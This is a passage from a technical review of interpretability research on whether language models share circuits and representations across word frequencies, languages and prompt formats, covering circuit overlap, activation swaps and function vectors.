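In the largest model, these edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. The lowest efficiency was 81 per cent, in the smallest model, which does the task poorly. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03. If the extra edges had been specialised for rare or common words, they should have helped much less on the other bands.

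These percentages measure how much of a gain carries over, not a whole circuit's accuracy on another band. Whole circuits also transferred well in most of the models, but less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were right on 92 per cent of prompts from the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands were right on 72 per cent of prompts from the rarer bands. The circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for more common words, as in the toy example with 300 and 100 edges.

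Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a table it memorised in training. In six of these models, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not recall, and removing the MLPs damaged recall but not copying. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for two samples of the same rule. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so overlap and transfer agreed when the mechanisms differed.

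The team repeated the main test on verb agreement, using nouns of different frequencies, and transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent. For the copying task, they also swapped the whole residual stream at the last position between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly the same rate as for swaps within a band. These swaps worked best close to the output (at layer 23 of 24 in one model), so they may have moved only the finished answer. The transfer results are stronger evidence that the bands share a mechanism, but changing word frequency is a much smaller change than switching from English to French.

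Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differ. They found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They required a stricter kind of circuit, called a sheaf, which has to work when every other edge contributes zero. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the correct name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. The overlap was between 4 and 8 per cent in eight of nine benchmark tasks and 11 per cent in the ninth. Chen and colleagues describe these figures as close to chance, though random sets the size of the two sheaves would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many as the sheaves did.

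Circuits can have low overlap even without the penalty. With another discovery method and no penalty, the least similar circuits for the name task overlapped by 6.4 per cent when the search rewarded only the correct name, and by 34 per cent when it rewarded matching the model's whole next-token distribution. More circuits can meet the narrower goal, so two searches can easily find different edges.

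Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid mechanisms, which are already active when the model runs normally. One of their results fits poorly with the claim that these mechanisms are already active. When they removed the first sheaf's edges and left the rest of the model in place, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. The second sheaf can do the task by itself, but it evidently can't do it within the full model when the first sheaf's edges are missing. That may be because the 96 edges the two sheaves share are essential, or because the rest of the model interferes.

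The shared edges matter more than you would expect from how few there are. Twenty sheaves that the team found with the penalty had only 11 edges in common, or 0.15 per cent of the 7,382 that appeared in at least one of them, but those 11 edges alone chose the correct name more than 90 per cent of the time. Three of them, which connect the input to the first MLP, that MLP to one attention head, and that head to the output, chose it 86.7 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues object that even these three are not necessary. When they divided the prompts by the order of the two names, they found good circuits for each group without them.

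### Parts that any task would use

High overlap can mislead in the opposite direction. As we saw, circuits for unrelated tasks share many components. Li and Subramani also tested whether each circuit matters specifically for its own task. They set the activations of a task's circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy fell, then did the same with the circuits of the five other tasks.

With EAP-IG and circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. An addition circuit was therefore about as important for answering science questions as it was for adding. In every task except addition, removing the components that a pair of circuits shared did the most damage. For addition, removing the exclusive components did the most damage, reducing accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25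 per cent on the other tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the token at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task.

Using smaller parts solves this problem but creates another. For circuits of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons varied greatly between prompts for the same task. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each prompt and collected the units that appeared in at least half of the circuits. These common units made up 89 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but only 4 per cent when they were neurons. So the neurons for an English sentence and its French translation might differ only because neurons vary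 from sentence to sentence, even within one language.

Circuit transfer can also give false positives. The study of task variants found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for addition, for entity binding, and for a dataset split evenly between the two. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
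| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit did worse on entity binding than a model with nothing intact, and the entity-binding circuit did little better on addition. The mixed circuit worked on both. It shared about 15 per cent of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent with both, so it seems to combine two mechanisms. Similarly, a circuit found on English prompts that cover several sentence types might transfer to French because it contains one mechanism that French uses, along with others that French doesn't use.

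The result also depends on what the researcher keeps intact. For an attention head in the circuit, the researcher can preserve only its listed edges or everything it sends. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two options for the edges shared by all their conditions, and accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher with the second. A transfer test that preserves whole components is therefore much easier to pass.

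### Replacing one stage at a time

Two conditions may share one step of a circuit and not another, but an overlap score or transfer test for the whole circuit gives a single result. A more detailed test divides the circuit into stages and replaces them one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) developed this approach to compare images and text, and Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, applied it to two ways of describing where an object is.

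Their prompts first list the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "the peach is in Box 1", and then change them, as in "Put the watch into Box 1". The model must complete "Box 1 contains the", and either object is a correct answer. In CodeLlama-13B, they found one circuit that produces the object from the opening description and another that produces the object added later. Each circuit has four groups of attention heads, which pass information along in order.

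| Group | What it does | Heads shared by the two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| D, early layers | At an earlier mention of the box, collects the object's position | Few |
| C, middle layers | At the box number in the question, reads that position from the earlier mention | Few |
| B, middle layers | At the last word, reads the position from the box number | Some |
| A, later layers | At the last word, finds the object and raises its score | Most of the four groups |

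Tang and colleagues then patched one group of heads at a time from one circuit into the other and counted how often the correct objects were among the model's two most probable next tokens. Patching group D gave the highest accuracy, even though the two circuits shared few heads in that group and those heads worked at different places in the text. They concluded that the heads do the same job in both circuits, connecting an object with its box.

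This is the reverse of what overlap would suggest, since group A had the most heads in common. But a group can also be easy to replace because it doesn't matter much. A researcher should also test the model with the group removed to rule this out. If the model does nearly as well without it, a successful replacement isn't evidence that the two groups do the same thing.

The team had better evidence for a shared code further along the circuit, where group B passes an object's position to group A. They took the main directions in which the residual stream varies at the last word and learned which ones to swap to change the answer for objects in the opening description. Swapping the same directions worked just as well for objects that a "Put" sentence had added, and directions learned on the added objects also worked for the described ones. So the model can use largely different heads to find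 the two kinds of object and still store their positions in the same code. Because every prompt in this experiment contains both kinds of object, the result doesn't depend on moving activations between different prompt formats.

### Similar features in six languages

Researchers can also measure overlap between learned features instead of heads or edges. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) did this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each of five small models, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems per model.

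For each of 78 combinations of model and layer, they trained two sparse autoencoders on the same activations. Both describe an activation with 128 active features out of several thousand. The first learns only to rebuild the activation accurately, while the second also learns to use similar features for the same problem in different languages. The language models never changed, so any increase in similarity comes from describing the same activations differently.

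The researchers then tested whether a feature's value in one language could replace its value in another. They took two runs on the same problem, found the features active in both, and copied their values from one run into the other. The rest of the activation stayed the same. They measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities at the end of its reasoning, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The score is

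$$\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{different languages}} - \text{KL}_{\text{same language}}}{\text{number of features swapped}}$$

and a lower score means that the features are more interchangeable.

| Model | Active features shared between languages, first autoencoder | Layers where the second autoencoder had a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15% in the earliest layers tested, 50–62% in the latest | 25 of 25 |
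| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | Mixed, with gains mainly in layers 1 to 6 of the 20 tested |

The second autoencoder made the features more similar across languages at nearly every layer of every model. Similarity increased most in Llama, but its interchangeability score improved at fewer than half its layers. In Gemma, similarity rose at all 16 layers, but swaps became more disruptive at each of them. The two measures consistently improved together only in the two Qwen models.

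Bogdanov and Huang repeated the swaps with values from a different problem and with random values, to check that swaps carry information about the particular problem. Swaps from the same problem were less disruptive in 89 per cent of 28 comparisons. The second autoencoder's features passed every test against a different problem, while the first's passed 71 per cent. This suggests that the extra training made the shared features more specific to the problem, even in models where it didn't make them easier to interchange.

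The score can mislead because it divides by the number of features swapped. Suppose swapping 60 features causes a net change of 0.60, and swapping 100 causes 0.70. The score falls from 0.010 to 0.007, which counts as an improvement, although the second swap disrupts the model more. The second autoencoder increased the number of shared features in Qwen but could barely increase it in Gemma, so the division may explain part of the difference between the two models. The test also covers few of the active features in Llama. With the first autoencoder, two languages share only about five to eight of the 128 active features, and the swaps leave the rest unchanged.

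### What overlap scores are good for

Overlap helps find where two conditions might differ, and is most reliable when it is very high or very low. If English and French circuits overlap no more than circuits for unrelated tasks, while circuits from two samples of English prompts overlap much more, circuit transfer will probably fail. This prediction assumes that each circuit works in its own language. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in their models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as their main ones recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy. If such a circuit fails in another condition, the failure is not evidence about the mechanism.

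An intermediate overlap score can lead researchers to miss a shared mechanism or infer one that isn't there. Running each circuit on the other condition's prompts helps catch both errors.

| Overlap | Circuit transfer | What might explain it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works both ways | A shared mechanism, or parts that every task needs | Whether removing an unrelated task's circuit does as much damage |
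| High | Fails in at least one direction | A few essential edges differ, or one condition needs an extra step | Which edges restore the behaviour when added |
| Low | Works both ways | A noisy search, or several routes to the same answer | Whether repeated searches agree on a smaller core |
| Low | Fails both ways | Different mechanisms, or different heads that write the same code | Whether an activation swap works between the conditions |

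Researchers could reduce some of these errors by changing the formula. Intersection over union is the same in both directions, so they could also report what share of each circuit the other contains, which would reveal when a larger circuit includes a smaller one. Hanna and colleagues propose weighting edges by importance, so that the edge from the input to the first MLP would count for more than one that barely affects the output. They add that researchers would then have to publish the edge scores along with their circuits.

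Repeating the search also helps separate shared edges from noise. In the copying task, 87 to 93 per cent of the edges found for only one band appeared in just one of three searches, while 57 to 82 per cent of the edges shared by all conditions appeared in all three. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Comparing English and French on the edges that most searches find would therefore remove much of the noise, but these circuits could still share MLPs that every task uses.

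## What swaps between languages have shown

Published experiments on swaps between languages use different methods. Some insert a whole activation from a run in one language into a run in another. Others learn a direction in one language and use it for swaps within a second. Still others set a feature to a chosen value without using a source run. Most of the results are positive, but they support different claims.

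### Asking for "lemon" and getting "book"

*Separating Tongue from Thought* uses word translation because the language and the concept can vary separately. In the source prompt, Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, has to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. In the base prompt, it has to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt contains five worked examples and ends with the opening quotation mark of the translation. The experiment copies the residual stream at that token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

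If a model represents language and concept separately, swapping activations between prompts could produce four answers, "lemon" or "book" in either Chinese or Italian. Three of these appeared, each in a different band of layers.

| Layer of the swap | Main answer | What the last position seems to hold by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Only that a translation comes next |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The output language |
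| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

The middle band is the most informative. "Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the model must have combined the language (Italian) from the source with the concept (lemon) from the base. The swap changed the output language before information about which word to translate had reached the last position. In the late band, the activation may only carry the finished answer.

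To test the early layers, the researchers used source prompts that listed random words in random languages and so implied no output language. Swaps up to layer 11 did not lower the probability of the right answer, which suggests that the last position does not yet hold the output language (Chinese) or the concept (lemon). Swaps from a source prompt without worked examples lowered that probability from layer 4 onwards. The researchers think that by then the model has marked the quotation mark as the place where a translation goes.

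The fourth answer, "book" in Chinese, cannot appear in this experiment because the language reaches the last position before the concept does, so no layer holds the source's concept without its language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* reports that Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when they studied how multilingual models recall facts. With that order, a swap in the middle band should give the source's answer in the base's language. The two studies used different tasks and different models, and either difference could explain the reversal. Even within the translation task, the middle band was smaller in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where language and concept seem to arrive closer together. Testing one fixed layer could therefore give different answers across tasks or models, even if all the models keep language and concept separate.

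To get "book" in Chinese, the researchers moved the swap to the word being translated. They replaced the activations at the last token of the French word for "lemon" with those from the German word for "book", which came from a prompt for translation into Italian. They did this at every layer from a chosen one to the top, because the concept seems to reach the prompt's last position gradually, between about layers 16 and 20. When the swap started at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave "book" in Chinese with high probability.

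### Averaging a concept over languages

This result still has two possible explanations. The model might turn every input word into a language-independent concept, then express that concept in the output language. Or it might always store a concept together with its language and have a separate translation step for each pair of languages. With *n* languages, the first design needs *n* output steps and the second needs *n*(*n* − 1). For ten languages, that is 10 steps in the first design and 90 in the second. The swap from German fits both, since the second design could include a German-to-Chinese step.

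To test whether the model represents concepts independently of language, the researchers wrote five source prompts for the same concept, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They inserted the average of the five activations into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the five activations share a concept that doesn't depend on language, the average preserves it. If concepts are inseparable from their languages, the average mixes five different representations, and a step that translates from one particular language should work poorly on it.

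The probability of the correct Chinese word rose above its level with the German source alone, as it also did in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained to be multilingual. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples gave no gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. One proposed explanation is that averaging works like a majority vote: when the model maps a word in one language to the wrong concept, the other languages correct it.

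This is good evidence against a model that relies only on pair-by-pair translation. It is weaker evidence against a mixed design, in which the model uses both a shared part and a language-specific part of each activation, because averaging would preserve the shared part. Another weakness is that Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so one of the averaged activations came from the Chinese word for "book". The swap from German alone doesn't have this problem, but it can't separate the two explanations. All the concepts were simple ones that a person could draw, and the researchers mention that words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

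### When shared concepts appear in training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model starts with separate concepts for each language and merges them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, they repeated the averaging test on 26 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages.

They improved the test in three ways. They left English and both languages of the base prompt out of the average, which removes the problem with Chinese. For a French-to-English base prompt, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They used 398 nouns, including abstract ones, and required the whole word to be correct, not only its first token. They also compared the result of each swap with how often the model translated the source word correctly without a swap.

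For most language pairs, swapping in average activations worked at least as well as ordinary translation from early in training. The team also tried a source prompt that only asked the model to copy an English word. If concepts first formed in English and other languages joined later, this prompt should have had a clear early lead. It led slightly at first when the output language was English, but when the output was Chinese or Russian, it did no better than the average and sometimes worse.

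The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, a little over 1 per cent of the model's training text, so the model could have briefly had separate concepts for different languages before then. Results for OLMo-2 7B are less clear. Its developers trained it on an English corpus, which probably contained stray text in other languages, and its first checkpoint came after 1 billion tokens. In this model, the English copying source was generally stronger than the average, especially at the start, and swaps with the average improved during training. How early concepts become shared may therefore depend on how much multilingual text is in the training data.

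Körner and colleagues also had native speakers read the model's outputs, and concluded that some apparent gains were not better translation. Without the swap, the model translated the French "avocat" as "avocado" when the expected answer was "attorney". With the average, it answered "attorney", because the other languages in the average have separate words for the two. Similarly, it translated the Spanish "mañana" as "morning" without the swap and "tomorrow" with it. The model also tended to copy French words that look English, such as "tour", and the swap made it write "tower" instead. These effects could also explain part of the gain from averaging in Llama 2.

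In the control, where the source and base prompts used the same two languages, the swap did no better than ordinary translation, and in lower-resource languages it often did worse. The team infers that the swap doesn't entirely overwrite what the model had computed about the original word. If so, a failed swap between languages may reflect information left over from the base run rather than a difference in encoding.

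The benefit of swaps also depended on the output language. It was largest for English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. For the rarest words in French and Spanish prompts, the average caused more errors than it corrected. A model can share a concept across languages in its middle layers and still be poor at putting it into words in a particular language.

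### Repairing wrong answers with English activations

*Can you map it to English?* tested reading comprehension, which is harder for a model than translating single words. It used multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. There were 148 such questions in Italian. The paper predicted that inserting the activation from the English version would correct the answer if the Italian run had failed to build the right representation.

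Both prompts end with the word for "answer" and a colon, and the model then answers with a letter. The researchers swapped the residual stream from the English run into the Italian run at one of the last two tokens, one layer at a time. At the last token, few answers changed before layer 16, and nearly all changed at the top layer. The top-layer result is trivial because the model then chooses its letter from the English run's final activation. At the second-to-last token, the number of corrected answers jumped at layer 14 and dropped in the late layers, by which point the Italian run's answer was already set.

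The correct letter is the same in both languages, so the researchers also ran their control, an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. At layer 14 and the second-to-last token, the matching question corrected 68.9 per cent of the answers (about 102 of 148), while the unrelated one corrected 27.7 per cent (about 41). So about two-fifths of the corrections could have come from the letter alone, and the rest needed something specific to the question. In French, the model was also more confident after corrections from the matching question than after those from the control.

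These results show that an activation from an English passage can carry information that an Italian run can use, but not what that information is. The control rules out the possibility that it is just the letter of the right option. However, the model may have already worked out the content of that option in English, leaving the Italian run only to find the option that matches it. In that case the two languages share a code for the answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether they share the reasoning. The researchers call for work that separates the alignment of concepts from the production of the next token.

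Another limit is that the study used only questions that the model got wrong. Repairing a failed run shows what is enough to fix it, but doesn't show how the model works when it answers correctly in Italian, as it did for 69 per cent of the questions. A more direct test would take two different questions that the model answers correctly in both languages, insert the English activation for one into the Italian run for the other, and check whether the model switches to the first question's answer. The study also compared other languages only with English. Swapping in activations from a Spanish run, or from an Italian paraphrase that the model gets right, would show whether the repair needs English activations or works with activations from any successful run.

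The study's evidence about unmodified runs is weaker. The researchers measured whether the model's activations for a text resembled those for its English translation more than those for a different text. In 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and measure, this was more often true for questions the model answered correctly in both languages than for those it got right only in English. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant.

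### One grammatical feature in many languages

Grammar is a harder test than vocabulary, because languages mark number, gender and tense in different ways. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found consistent circuits for verb agreement in Gemma 2B between English and Spanish. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features in 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that most affected its output.

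These sets of features overlapped between languages by up to 50 per cent. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing the features that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' performance in Llama-3-8B to 61 per cent. Removing only the quarter of those features that mattered in the most languages lowered it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop.

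A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the team also tested the features during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one feature for each concept, such as past tense, and set it to a multiple of its highest recorded value at every step of the translation. They predicted that only that concept would change in the translation. Changing one feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, though not for every concept, and the other concepts rarely changed.

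The researchers used the same feature in every language, but they set its value themselves instead of copying an activation from one language to another. They had to tune that value for each concept and language, usually beyond the range the feature reaches on ordinary text, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. The experiment shows that one feature can control grammar in several languages. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this feature for ordinary sentences in those languages, since a large enough change might work through a mechanism that ordinary text leaves inactive.

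### A direction learned in one language and tested in others

In August 2026, Boguraev and colleagues published the broadest test so far. They took every value from a real sentence to avoid artificial ones. They studied three constructions in two models built for many languages, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion), and in two that were not, the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Most of the languages were European, but they also included Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Not every language has all three constructions.

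| Construction | English example | Next word | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Object question | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | 7 |

In the third construction, "what" is already the object of "saw", so the sentence can end. After "that", the verb still needs an object.

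For each language, construction, word position and layer, the team used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in the residual stream. They froze it and tested it on 100 new pairs of sentences in every language with that construction. When they tested an English direction in French, both the base and the source were French sentences, so only the direction came from English. This report calls this a within-condition swap along a direction learned in another condition. It supports a narrower claim than a French-to-English swap would.

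Suppose that English and French both store grammatical number along the same line, but English uses −1 for singular and +1 for plural, while French uses 4 for singular and 2 for plural. Swapping values between French sentences along the direction found in English would work, because a French 2 would replace a French 4, and the later layers treat 2 as plural in French. If a researcher inserted the French values into an English sentence, though, both would count as plural, since both are positive. Swaps within French can therefore show that the two languages use the same line, but not that they use the same positions along it. But these swaps do keep language and word order constant, which avoids most of the divergence that worries sceptics.

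The team scored each swap by how far it shifted the odds from the base's word to the source's word, for example from "est" to "sont". They did not require the new word to rank first. They used two main controls for accidental effects. In one, they kept the sentences but measured the odds of two unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give", which a direction for grammatical number should not affect. In the other, they tested each direction on the other two constructions. They also took directions trained on "is" and "are" and tested them on "has" and "have".

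Transfer between languages was significantly above both main controls in all 72 comparisons (three constructions, three word positions, four models and two controls). With new verb forms, the results were similar for agreement, but for the object question, transfer was clearly above the unrelated-word control in only 4 of 12 comparisons. The team attributes this partly to the small number of languages for that construction.

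The researchers considered whether their directions capture only translation. All the sentences come from templates with matching words, so a direction might encode the difference between "man" and "men" and their equivalents in other languages, not an abstract plural. The success with "has" and "have" counts against a direction tied to particular verbs. But the nouns stayed the same, so this control doesn't show whether the direction represents agreement or the number of the noun. The researchers also point out that transfer depends on how similar the two languages' grammars are, which they would not expect if the directions only matched translated words.

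The study's most distinctive result is that transfer was lower between languages that were further apart grammatically, at all nine word positions. The team measured the distance between two languages using a database of grammatical properties, then estimated its effect with a regression that gives each model and each language its own baseline. A one-standard-deviation increase in distance lowered the score by 0.32 to 1.04. Larger models did not transfer significantly more or less than smaller ones, although with only four models a real effect would be hard to detect. At three of the six agreement and gender positions, distance mattered slightly more in the larger models.

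Language family only partly explains how well directions transfer. In 13 of 36 comparisons, seven for agreement and six for gender, directions transferred significantly better within a family than to all languages. Scores for how neatly the languages cluster by family ran from −0.44 to 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means tight, separate groups, and most were close to zero. In mGPT, some languages acted as hubs: their directions worked well in other languages, and directions from other languages worked well in them. The hubs tended to be grammatically close to the other languages in the sample. These correlations use only 7 to 13 languages, and the team calls them suggestive.

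The cause of the gradient is unclear. The team found that languages with similar grammars also share more word pieces and more words of common origin, and they did not have enough data to separate these factors. Shared word pieces can't be the whole explanation, because transfer was also above the controls between languages with different scripts.

### What partial transfer means

The shared-mechanism hypothesis is a yes-or-no claim, but these experiments measure how much of an effect carries over from one language to another. A direction learned in Italian might have nearly its full effect in Spanish and half of it in Farsi. The half effect in Farsi could have several explanations.

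One is that the languages store number along similar but not identical directions. Suppose French has its own direction *f*, that English has the direction *e*, and that the two are at an angle *θ*. Let *d* be the distance between singular and plural along *f* in French. Swapping along *e* moves the French state by *d* cos *θ* in the direction *e*, and only part of that movement lies along *f*:

$$\text{change along } f = d\cos\theta \cdot \cos\theta = d\cos^2\theta$$

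If the later layers respond in proportion, the English direction has cos² *θ* of the effect of the French one.

| Angle between the two directions | Share of the effect that transfers |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 75% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 60° | 25% |
| 90° | 0% |

In a model like this, whether two languages share a code is a matter of degree. It depends on the angle between their codes, and no particular angle separates one code from two. The findings of Boguraev and colleagues fit this picture better than one with a separate mechanism for each language family, because the languages do not fall into clean groups.

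The same numbers could also come from codes that are partly shared. If every plural carries one signal common to all languages and an equally strong one specific to its own language, the English and French directions are 60 degrees apart and 25 per cent of the effect transfers. Half of the signal is then definitely the same mechanism and half is not. The angle can't distinguish this from a single code that has drifted, but finding the components that write each signal might.

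A third possibility is that transfer is complete in some sentences and absent in others, which an average score would not reveal. A direction might work in every French sentence with a regular plural and fail in those with an irregular one. Scores for individual sentences would then form two separate groups instead of one group in the middle.

Finally, a low score may reflect how hard the model's output is to change in the test language, rather than anything about the code. For their comparisons with the controls, Boguraev and colleagues divided the transferred effect by the effect in the language that supplied the direction. Suppose an English direction scores 8 in English and 4 in French, and the best French direction also scores 4 in French. The ratio is 0.5, even though the English direction works as well in French as the best French one. The regression on grammatical distance gives each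 test language its own baseline, which largely avoids this problem and makes it an unlikely explanation for the gradient. In a related result, Körner and colleagues found that the success of their swaps depended on how well the model could write in the output language.

How much transfer is enough depends on the purpose. Controlling grammatical number in Italian with a direction learned in Spanish requires a large effect in nearly every sentence. Showing that the two languages are not fully separate requires only transfer clearly above the controls. Showing that they have an identical code requires transfer as high as the ceiling within one language, plus a swap that moves the values as well as the direction.

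Two directions learned from different samples of English sentences will not match exactly, which limits how similar an English and a Dutch direction can be expected to look. If two English directions are typically 20 degrees apart, an English and a Dutch direction at 25 degrees are nearly as similar as the method could find them. Boguraev's team has published all of its learned directions, so other researchers can measure the angles between languages. To know which angles count as small, they would also need to train more directions on new samples from the same language.

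## What swaps between prompt formats have shown

Prompts in different formats often have the same correct answer, so a swap between them may succeed only because it carries over the finished answer. The experiments below differ mainly in how well they rule this out.

### A vector for a task

Much of this research builds on function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted from few-shot prompts. These prompts teach a task by example, such as a list of words each followed by its opposite. The team suspected that a few attention heads write a compact description of the task at the last token, and found them in this way:

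1. Run the model on many few-shot prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer teach the task.
3. Replace one head's output in a shuffled prompt with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Average the rise over many tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the team kept 10 of 448 heads.
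5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task.

With *p̃* for a shuffled prompt, *y* for the correct answer and *ā* for a head's average output on the task, the effect of head *a* and the function vector *v* are

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}), \qquad v = \sum_{a\, \in\, \text{kept heads}} \bar{a}$$

The researchers tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. They tried shuffled prompts and prompts that contained only the query word. These are the average accuracies over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly after ten examples.

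| Model | Shuffled prompt | With the vector | Bare prompt | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to continue "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x, it gave the word's opposite in 0.3 per cent of cases without the vector and 68 per cent with it.

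The vector doesn't supply a finished answer, because it is an average over prompts with many different answers. Adding it in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it starts a computation in later layers. Todd and colleagues concluded that the task representation from few-shot prompts is similar to the one a model uses in natural text, and other researchers came to treat function vectors as representations of the task itself.

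But a bare word specifies no task, so the vector supplies one without conflicting with instructions in the prompt. The result shows that a model can use the vector in a new setting, but not that a prompt in another format would have produced the same vector. The transfer was also incomplete. In 20 prompts with different layouts, GPT-J's average accuracy was 76 per cent with shuffled examples and 40 per cent with no examples, compared with 91 and 58 per cent in the original layout.

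To test whether other formats produce the same vector, researchers have to extract one from each format and compare them. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) adapted the extraction method to instructions, which describe the task in words. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that the 2025 paper found that instructions mostly rely on different heads than few-shot examples do.

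### One concept in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for seven concepts: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. They wrote few-shot prompts for each concept in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. They used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

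They compared vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts of the same type had an average similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. This held even for three heads that were among the ten most important in all three formats. The team concluded that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", not just "antonym".

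Near-orthogonal vectors suggest separate codes, but they can still share a part that represents the concept. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a format part *f* and a concept part *c*, all the different parts are at right angles to each other, and *c* is identical in both formats. Then

$$\cos(\text{same format, different concepts}) = \frac{\lVert f\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{different formats, same concept}) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2}$$

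The two add up to 1, so if the first is 0.9, the second is 0.1, and the vectors are 84 degrees apart even though they have the same concept part. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would remove most of *f* and reveal the shared part if there is one. The team's score for how strongly vectors group by concept is computed from the same whole-vector similarities, so it is also mostly sensitive to the format.

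Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that do represent concepts in the same way across formats. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and gave it a high score if prompts with the same concept produced similar outputs whatever their format. They then added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to make what they call concept vectors. In all four models, none of the top five heads by this score were among the top five function-vector heads, although both sets were in similar layers. Concept vectors group by concept partly because the team chose heads that do, so tests that intervene in the model are more informative.

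### Into and out of multiple choice

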